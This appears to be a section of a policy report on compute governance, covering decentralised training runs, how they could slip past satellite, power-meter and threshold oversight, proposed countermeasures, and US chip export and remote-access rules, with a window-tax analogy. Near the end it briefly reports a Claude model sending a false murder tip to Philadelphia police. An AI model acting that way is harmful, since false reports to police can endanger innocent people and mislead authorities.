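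Covenant-72B slightly outscored Llama 2 70B on MMLU with little more than half the compute, but did worse on two tests of common sense. Covenant had an advantage in this comparison because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and training data have improved greatly since. The results are good evidence that training over the internet can produce a working model of this size, but weak evidence that such training is as efficient as training in one place. *ImportAI 449* describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might seem a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

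Covenant-72B also used far less compute than frontier models. Training Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much. At most 20 servers contributed to each round of Covenant-72B's training. If each had eight B200s, together they equalled about 400 H100s, whereas the New Carlisle data centre alone equals about 700,000.

Later projects have not closed the gap. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that Covenant's team left the network and that its successors announced a far larger run. The successor project has released dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a 10-billion-parameter model from an open competition. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* describes a demonstration, short of a full training run, that tested the method on a 176-billion-parameter model using four computers connected by the internet.

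The most unusual of the later runs used ordinary people's hardware. *Agora* (2026) reports that Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 330 computers that joined and left freely. Most of the computers had consumer graphics cards. The run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of Covenant-72B's total.

### How large decentralised runs could get

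Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that they would, and the runs completed so far in 2026 support that doubt. Another year of 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by now, some twenty times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

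Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle to training over many sites is finding enough chips, and looked at two older networks to judge how many people might contribute. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day run would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as was used to train GPT-4, though Kryś and colleagues warn that this raw speed doesn't translate directly to AI training. Bitcoin's network has equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt AI site that could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Since Bitcoin relied on payment rather than goodwill, a training network would probably have to pay its participants well to reach the frontier.

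A small network can't make up for a shortage of chips by training for years. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first.

### What happens to each kind of oversight

If a company splits a 10-gigawatt training run among a dozen data centres, the sites still average more than 800 MW each and are easy to spot in satellite images. But an inspector can no longer infer the size of the largest possible run from the largest site. The cluster-reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 had this weakness because it covered only clusters within a single data centre.

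Decentralised sites can draw far less power than the 10 MW or so at which satellite detection becomes reliable. An eight-chip server like those in the Covenant run would draw about 17 kW. All 20 servers together would have drawn only a third of a megawatt, so satellites would probably have missed them even in a single building. Spreading out does more to hide a run of 10^26 FLOP from satellites, because such a run needs about 42 MW at a single site.

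Power meters should still detect training at larger sites. Chips within each site still work in step, so the training pulse should remain, and the pauses for long-distance exchanges add a slower rhythm. Kryś and colleagues think operators could probably disguise the slower rhythm. The main difficulty is that an inspector would have to know where every site was and have a meter at each. Software that analyses cloud companies' records faces a similar problem. Ansari reports that such software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but that accuracy falls when a developer divides the work among several providers.

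A compute threshold applies to the total compute used in training, wherever the chips are, so an honest developer still has to count the compute from every site. Covenant-72B exceeded the EU's threshold for general-purpose models but reached only about a twentieth of the threshold for systemic risk. Covenant AI knew the total and published the data needed to calculate it. In a fully decentralised run, it might be unclear who had to report, and a participant might know only their own share.

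Shutting down a decentralised run could be harder still. Covenant-72B had about 24 active participants for its 20 places, so others could quickly replace anyone who left, and police could have seized several servers without stopping the run. But participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at one American company, Cloudflare, and relied on a validator to choose which updates to use. A government could probably have interrupted the run by acting against either. Kryś and colleagues worry about future networks in which the computers coordinate directly with one another, leaving no such place to intervene.

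With Pluralis's method, no participant ever has all the weights, either. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to train and run a model together without letting any participant extract the whole model. This could prevent a leak like that of Meta's LLaMA, but officials would have no single company to order to withdraw the model, as they ordered Anthropic to do with Fable 5.

### Countermeasures against hidden runs

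*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates deliberate evasion and finds that a developer could exceed existing compute thresholds using only small sites, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. However, the model extrapolates far beyond published experiments. The paper also rates six countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
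|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration of clusters with a lot of memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

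Monitoring network traffic works poorly because most of it is encrypted and low-communication training sends too little data to stand out. The recommended measures are instead designed to detect chips, money and people. Training across many sites is less efficient than training in one place, so a developer needs more chips for the same result and will find it harder to avoid a registry. The developer also needs more staff to buy, install and repair the equipment, any of whom might report it.

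Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty that results from their report. The Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling, but a programme to catch hidden training would also have to reward reports of unauthorised training runs.

The memory rule addresses a gap in existing proposals, which define a reportable cluster by its speed alone. Memory limits how large a model a site can train, and some chips have a lot of it for their speed. Rahman would therefore require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Ordinary research workstations and single eight-H100 servers would be exempt. A developer could still evade the rule, but would have to use more sites or settle for a worse model.

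For short-notice inspections, Rahman points to the arrangement that let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year. Inspectors would need to visit suspected sites at the same time, because some training methods can continue after a few sites are lost. Financial investigators could also look for large undeclared chip purchases, as they already look for payments that criminals have split up to avoid bank reporting rules.

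These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the highest-rated measure, location checks, is not yet available for most chips. Manufacturers would have to build the checks into new chips, and many chips already in use can't be upgraded. A registry started now would have to rely on owners to declare their existing chips, at least at first.

### Three tasks for an international agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten discuss this distinction between new and existing chips. They divide enforcement of an international agreement into three tasks and ask which would fail first if building a dangerous model took less and less compute.

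| Task | Main methods | As the compute needed falls |
|---|---|---|
| Keep monitored chips within the rules | Inspectors, cameras, meters and, if necessary, cutting the power | Still works, but costs more |
| Bring new chips under monitoring | Tracking from the factory to an approved site | Holds up while few companies can make advanced chips |
| Find existing chips outside the system | Satellite images, power records, sales records and informants | Fails first |

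Searches for hidden chips fail first because small sites are hard to tell from ordinary businesses and employ few people who could report them. Chip tracking doesn't depend on the size of the site because it starts at a handful of factories and packaging plants, which governments could order to stop production if tracking broke down. A secret chip factory would be easier to find than the small data centres it supplied.

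If the tracking of new chips works, no more chips can reach hidden sites, so inspectors would have to search mainly at the start of the agreement, with help from sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the chips whose owners are still unknown, leaving around a million untraced. That number is a very rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

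Most of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed focus more on keeping monitored chips within the rules than on the other tasks. This matters because a country could pass every inspection at its declared sites while training a banned model elsewhere. Since progress may be harder in detection, they don't conclude that all the research should go into it.

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis covers only specialised AI chips and leaves out consumer graphics cards, yet Pluralis trained a model mostly on those. That model was far too small to be a concern, but the gap would matter more if training methods or low-communication techniques improved. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that governments agree to the inspections and carry them out, so they assess whether chip tracking could work, not whether states would accept it.

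### Running models on personal devices

People can also share the work of running a finished model. With BigScience's *Petals*, each user loads part of a model onto their own graphics card and joins a network of people running the other parts. Petals supports models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. It runs Llama 2 70B at up to six tokens (four or five words) a second, which is fast enough for a chatbot. But at that speed, a reasoning model that wrote 10,000 tokens of working before answering would take about 28 minutes.

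The delay comes partly from sending results between computers for every token. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) tested a method that produces a whole passage in each pass through the network. They ran a 75.8-billion-parameter version on three computers connected by the public internet, but those computers had data-centre chips, and the tests of text quality used a much smaller model.

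On a single device, memory speed matters most, because the processor has to read the model's active weights from memory for every token it writes. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes and the device reads 100 gigabytes a second, it can't write more than about 1.4 tokens a second. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) describes experimental chips that avoid much of this traffic by computing inside the memory. For networks of computers, it cites a technique that checks several guessed tokens at once and makes inference over 2.5 times as fast.

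Sellers of such systems advertise independence from a provider. McKelvey (2026), in *Mesh LLM*, promotes software that combines a company's existing computers, and says it gives customers control over their data, their costs and when a model changes. But serving a strong model to millions of people, or running thousands of agents at once, still requires many specialised chips, and Kryś and colleagues think this gives governments a way to intervene. Personal devices are more of a problem for rules meant to stop one person from misusing a single copy of a model.

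### Forces for and against concentration

Memory requirements also give large sites an advantage in training. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, explains that a common training method needs 16 bytes of memory per weight, far more than running the finished model does. A B200 chip has about 199 gigabytes of memory, so training a large model this way takes many chips.

- Covenant-72B: 72.7 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 1,160 gigabytes, or at least 6 B200s
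- A model with 535 billion weights: 535 billion × 16 bytes = 8,560 gigabytes, or at least 44 B200s

Without special measures to save memory, every participant in a run like Covenant's would therefore need at least 44 of these chips to train the larger model. Fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, according to Kryś and colleagues, so high memory prices keep small participants out. Dividing the model among participants reduces the memory each one needs but increases the traffic between them. BlockTrain avoids some of that traffic by training each part separately. Its workers needed only a few gigabytes of memory each, but the model was small.

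Marin, a project that develops its models in the open, actually trained the model with 535 billion weights, using a cluster of tightly connected Nvidia chips. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that pretraining finished on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens. The model uses about 23 billion of its weights for each token, so the run took roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. A group that wants to develop AI openly may therefore still prefer to use one large cluster.

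Big companies can also adopt any technique that helps decentralised networks, and Google DeepMind invented one of the most important. They may eventually need such techniques. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, moving data between chips makes three-month runs inefficient above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 40 times Grok 4's run, so at fivefold growth a year developers would reach the limit in a little over two years. For now, they are building larger sites. New Carlisle has more than doubled since December 2025, when Epoch AI put it at about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

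Electricity shortages, however, favour decentralised training, as does the number of chips that sit idle part of the time. Supporters also have political reasons for wanting it. They hope that models owned by many people would stop a few companies or governments from controlling a technology that everyone depends on. Kryś and colleagues take this benefit seriously but do not judge whether decentralisation would be good overall. So far, though, training the most capable of these models has required participants to supply a server full of Nvidia's data-centre chips, which excludes nearly everyone.

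Training across many sites might also make use of data that a central developer would struggle to get because owners won't hand it over, such as private conversations, car sensor readings or security footage. Each owner could train on their own data and share only the resulting model updates, which might also let countries cooperate without moving data across borders. Covenant-72B was pretrained mainly on public web text and Pluralis's model entirely on it, so neither run tested this idea.

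## How companies and states respond to what is measured

A developer who splits a training run among small sites to escape notice is acting much as English householders did in the eighteenth century, when they bricked up windows because Parliament taxed homes by the number of windows. Tax collectors recorded the counts, so economists can still measure how householders responded.

The government had taxed fireplaces first. From 1662, collectors entered homes to count hearths and stoves, which people resented. After the window tax began in 1696, collectors could count from the street. Both taxes were meant to charge people according to their wealth, which officials could not see. Counting windows was less intrusive, but the number of windows was a poor guide to wealth. As Oates and Schwab recount in *The Window Tax* (2015), Adam Smith complained that a country house renting for £10 might have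 more windows than a London house renting for £500.

From 1747, houses with nine windows or fewer were exempt from the window tax. Houses with 10 to 14 windows were taxed at 6 pence per window, so a tenth window cost the owner 60 pence (5 shillings) a year, when the average income was a little under 400 shillings. The rate rose to 9 pence per window at 15 windows and to a shilling (12 pence) at 20. Oates and Schwab collected records for 496 houses between 1747 and 1757, most of them in the market town of Ludlow.

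| Windows | Window tax, in shillings a year | Share of houses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4.2% |
| 9 | 0 | 18.8% |
| 10 | 5 | 4.2% |
| 13 | 6.5 | 6.0% |
| 14 | 7 | 17.7% |
| 15 | 11.25 | 1.6% |
| 18 | 13.5 | 3.4% |
| 19 | 14.25 | 6.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 1.0% |

In 1761 Parliament extended the window tax to houses with eight or nine windows. Among 170 houses recorded over the next few years, 27.4% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The later houses were in a different part of England, so the two samples aren't strictly comparable. But only 5.1% of the later houses had six windows and 2.9% had eight, and it is hard to see what besides the tax could explain the peak at seven.

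Before 1747 many people avoided the window tax by covering their windows until the collector left. Parliament then introduced a fine of 20 shillings for each blocked window that a householder reopened without notice, and cheating seems to have fallen. The fine did not affect people who kept their windows bricked up, which was legal. Oates and Schwab estimate by simulation that for every £100 the tax raised, households lost about another £13 in the value of windows they would have liked to have. Households that stopped at nine windows paid no window tax, so their darker rooms brought the government no revenue. In city tenements the landlord paid the tax, but the tenants went without light and air, which doctors blamed for outbreaks of typhus.

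Economists use the term "notch" for a threshold at which the whole bill jumps. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a notch because a developer that slightly exceeds it takes on a full set of duties. Too few developers publish their training compute for anyone to check whether training runs bunch just below that threshold. Chips are easier to study because their makers publish specifications.

### Chips made to fit the limits

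In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that reached two limits at once, one for processing power and one for the speed of their links to other chips. Later rules call the first measure total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, compared with the limit of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip at the time, had a TPP of just under 5,000, and its links ran at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the second limit.

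*DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), testimony to Congress by an analyst at CSIS, reports that American officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on a much weaker chip from 2017. They thought Nvidia would need years to develop a new chip that met one limit but not the other. Instead, Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s, which slowed their links but left their processing power unchanged, and sold them as the A800. The H800 was a similarly modified H100. Officials knew by December 2022 that the policy wasn't working as intended, but didn't change it until October 2023.

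DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, despite their slower links. Many of its methods reduce the data that chips have to exchange, which Allen takes as strong evidence that it did use H800s. This doesn't rule out other chips, since a company with banned H100s would have had good reason not to mention them.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect in November 2023 and removed the test of link speed. It added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that companies couldn't get round the rule by combining many small, powerful chips. For a chip as dense as the H20, Nvidia's next model for China, the limit was a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368. The rule didn't limit memory speed, and the H20 reads its memory faster than an H100 does, which makes it useful for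 running trained models. In April 2025 Washington also began to require licences for chips with the H20's memory or link speeds.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the rules, allowing sales of much stronger chips, including the H200, if BIS approved each application. The new limits were a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS gives as another example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes a second. This time, officials seem to have set the limits to fit chips that already existed.

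| Rule | What it measured | Nvidia's chip for China | Known sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 together with link speed of 600 gigabytes a second | A800 and H800, with links at 400 | Over $9 billion in the year to October 2023, for all Nvidia products |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | H20, with a TPP of 2,368 | $4.6 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 |
| April 2025 | Memory speed and link speed | H20, only with a licence | Included above until the rule changed |
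| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second | H200, only with a licence | No total; the rule might allow almost 1 million chips |

The $9 billion can't be divided between the A800, the H800 and Nvidia's other products. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites the H200 figure as an estimate of what the rule permits. That estimate is more than twice the number of comparable chips Tang and Tran expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

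Tang and Tran also describe the conditions attached to H200 licences. Shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American customers, and the exporter must disclose who will use the chips remotely. The chips must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government charges a 25% tariff. This route lets American customs officers count the chips, much as collectors in Congo could count coltan on the path to an airstrip. The tariff also gives the government a financial interest in a trade that it used to forbid. If each chip is priced at $25,000, the tariff on a million H200s would raise about $6 billion.

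The Chinese government may not allow that many imports. Chinese regulators have reportedly approved some only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips, and warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary. Tang and Tran expect China to use the H200 temporarily while its own production grows. They doubt the sales will keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, which was meant to be the policy's long-term benefit.

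### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. BIS had long treated computing power supplied over the internet, like software used remotely, as outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres across Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese technology companies.

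BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued on 16 November, is an attempt to control the use of advanced chips as well as their location. It requires a licence to send these chips to an overseas data centre if the sender knows that the site will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes, which includes China.

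Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the test for "significant" as more than 12 million TPP, added up across the chips. Using the figures from the earlier worked example:

- Chips: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s
- Power: 760 × 1.3 kW ≈ 1 MW
- Computing in 90 days: 760 × 3.11 × 10^21 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

A customer renting just under the limit would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the limit is strict enough to block frontier training at any one site. But 43 such rentals could together finish the run in 90 days if training were as efficient across all of them as at one site. The rule therefore adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, defined as those that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. It is unclear whether this would cover sites that train separately and exchange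 updates about every 20 minutes, as participants did for Covenant-72B.

Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would add them together, and whether to keep computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and it came out on the day the rule took effect. Operators may now design their networks around the definition of a link, as householders once did around the definition of a window. (In 1848 a Cambridge professor had to pay the tax on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar.)

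Sellers and data centres must find out who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. If a data centre later starts supplying a Chinese company with more than the limit, its operator needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see online, are exempt because BIS doesn't consider them the same kind of threat. These systems can run on the same chips as a chatbot, so an operator relying on this exemption has to know what its customers are computing as well as who they are.

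The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Reports differ on when the rule starts to apply and what it covers. TechSpot wrote on 18 November that it "took effect immediately", but it took effect when the government published it the next day. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to the companies concerned have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead applies the 90 days to pending or ongoing chip sales, but the rule's text supports the first reading.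 Some shipments already on their way get a separate 30 days. Johnson also places the affected data centres in the embargoed countries, whereas the rule covers data centres elsewhere that serve companies from those countries.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's own press release (BIS, 2026). BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, will enforce it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of blocking action for months, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told *The Wall Street Journal* that Commerce had resisted to the end. A state can therefore have the information and legal power to act while one of its departments prefers not to.

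### Asking cloud companies who their customers are

The November rule is the latest of several attempts to make cloud companies identify their customers.

| Measure | What a cloud company would have to do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Verify foreign customers' identities and report their largest training runs | Still unfinished when President Biden left office |
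| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | In some cases, ask whether a customer intended to export the trained model | Never enforced; formally repealed in November 2026 |
| Conditions on H200 licences, January 2026 | Disclose remote users and keep out unauthorised ones | In force for licensed chips |
| Remote Access Security Act | Comply with export controls on cloud computing | Passed by the House of Representatives |
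| BIS rule, November 2026 | Check the headquarters and ownership of large customers | In force since 19 November |

The 2024 proposal came from two presidential orders. In January 2021, Donald Trump told the Commerce Department to have cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers. Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the reports on training. The proposal would have given officials records on a wide range of ordinary foreign customers. Under the Diffusion Rule, providers needed to ask customers about the finished model because they could be liable for helping a customer break the rules, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned.

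The November rule covers fewer customers than the 2024 proposal but requires providers to learn more about them. A passport or company registration isn't enough to establish who ultimately controls a customer. For example, a Singaporean firm with a hidden Chinese parent may have genuine papers. The rule also doesn't create a central record of each customer's use, so it would do little to help identify a customer who rented from several providers.

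It also leaves open what happens inside the United States, because the licence requirement applies to chips that someone exports or transfers abroad. Participants in a working group that Tang and Tran consulted thought it "quite doable" to attach conditions to chips sent abroad, but saw harder legal questions about foreigners using American data centres remotely. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to settle some of those questions.

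Closing one route may send customers to another. Tang and Tran expect that tighter rules on renting could increase demand for smuggled chips, or for cloud companies outside American control. More chip sales to China could reduce demand for rentals. They also argue that each extra layer of monitoring gives China another reason to rely on its own chips, which would shorten the time that American controls remain effective. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS issued the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). It is too early to tell which of these effects will dominate.

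### Why officials may prefer a few large companies

Officials who depend on records from a few chip sellers and cloud companies may come to favour large AI companies, because a few large companies are easier to monitor than thousands of small ones. The colonial governments Scott describes favoured plantations in much the same way.

Under the exemption in the November rule, an American company can bring chips into Malaysia in return for monthly reports, while a Malaysian company now needs a licence for the same chips. Security explains part of the difference, since American companies answer to American courts, but the exemption still favours large foreign companies over local ones. The White House accord of September 2026 likewise relies on promises from six companies.

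This is circumstantial evidence. No government has said it wants a more concentrated AI industry because that would be easier to regulate, and the high cost of chips and data centres had concentrated the industry before most of these rules existed. Governments also act against concentration. Johnson's article mentions an American antitrust investigation into Nvidia, and many countries are paying for AI capacity of their own.

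In the same work that made the main case for governing compute, Sastry, Heim and their co-authors warn that a government could use the power to cut off computing for its political interests as easily as for public safety. They therefore want legal and procedural safeguards on every control. They add that governments can use their control of compute to widen access to it, for instance by letting university researchers use large clusters. That is a fair reply to the claim that such control must always favour the biggest companies. It is less persuasive about power between countries, because a state that imports its chips has no say in the safeguards adopted by the country that exports them.

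### Privacy and the problem of split workloads

Regulators can count data centres from satellite images, but reading a cloud company's logs requires more intrusive access. Outside observation is often too rough to enforce a rule, so regulators have a reason to ask for that access.

Members of Tang and Tran's working group noted that if someone could evade a monitoring threshold by splitting a sensitive job among ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. Providers might then have to compare accounts by when they were active, how they coordinated their work and who paid. Most of those affected would be researchers, start-ups and ordinary businesses rather than foreign spies.

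Other members replied that a sensible threshold would apply only to large, expensive clusters, because ordinary work uses a tiny fraction of the computing needed for frontier training. Heim and colleagues say much the same, and would collect no more information than a rule needs. The strength of this reply depends on where the threshold is set. At $2 to $3 an hour each, renting 760 H100s costs $13 million to $20 million a year, and few customers spend that much. Renting a tenth as many would cost about $1.3 million to $2 million, which a well-funded start-up or a large university laboratory could afford. A regulator that lowers the threshold to catch split workloads would therefore cover more small users.

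### Harms that compute rules miss

Small models can do harm too. The Claude model that sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police was one of Anthropic's smallest, and people can generate fake images or run scams with models far below any compute threshold. As in Smith's complaint about windows, the quantity officials can count may be a poor guide to the one they care about.

Supporters of compute governance mostly accept this, and Heim and colleagues expect other rules to deal with harms from small models. The EU has such rules. Its duties for high-risk systems depend on the system's purpose, and its marking requirements apply to AI-generated content whatever the size of the model. Compute thresholds therefore don't have to displace other protections. In practice, though, a regulator with few staff may give most of its attention to the developers it can identify from a chip count.

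Supporters also want governments to review the limits regularly as chips and methods improve. Parliament changed the window tax many times, mostly to raise more money, and kept it for 155 years. Oates and Schwab attribute its survival partly to the government's constant need for revenue. The executive order that introduced the threshold of 10^26 FLOP is no longer in force, but New York will begin applying the same threshold in January 2027.
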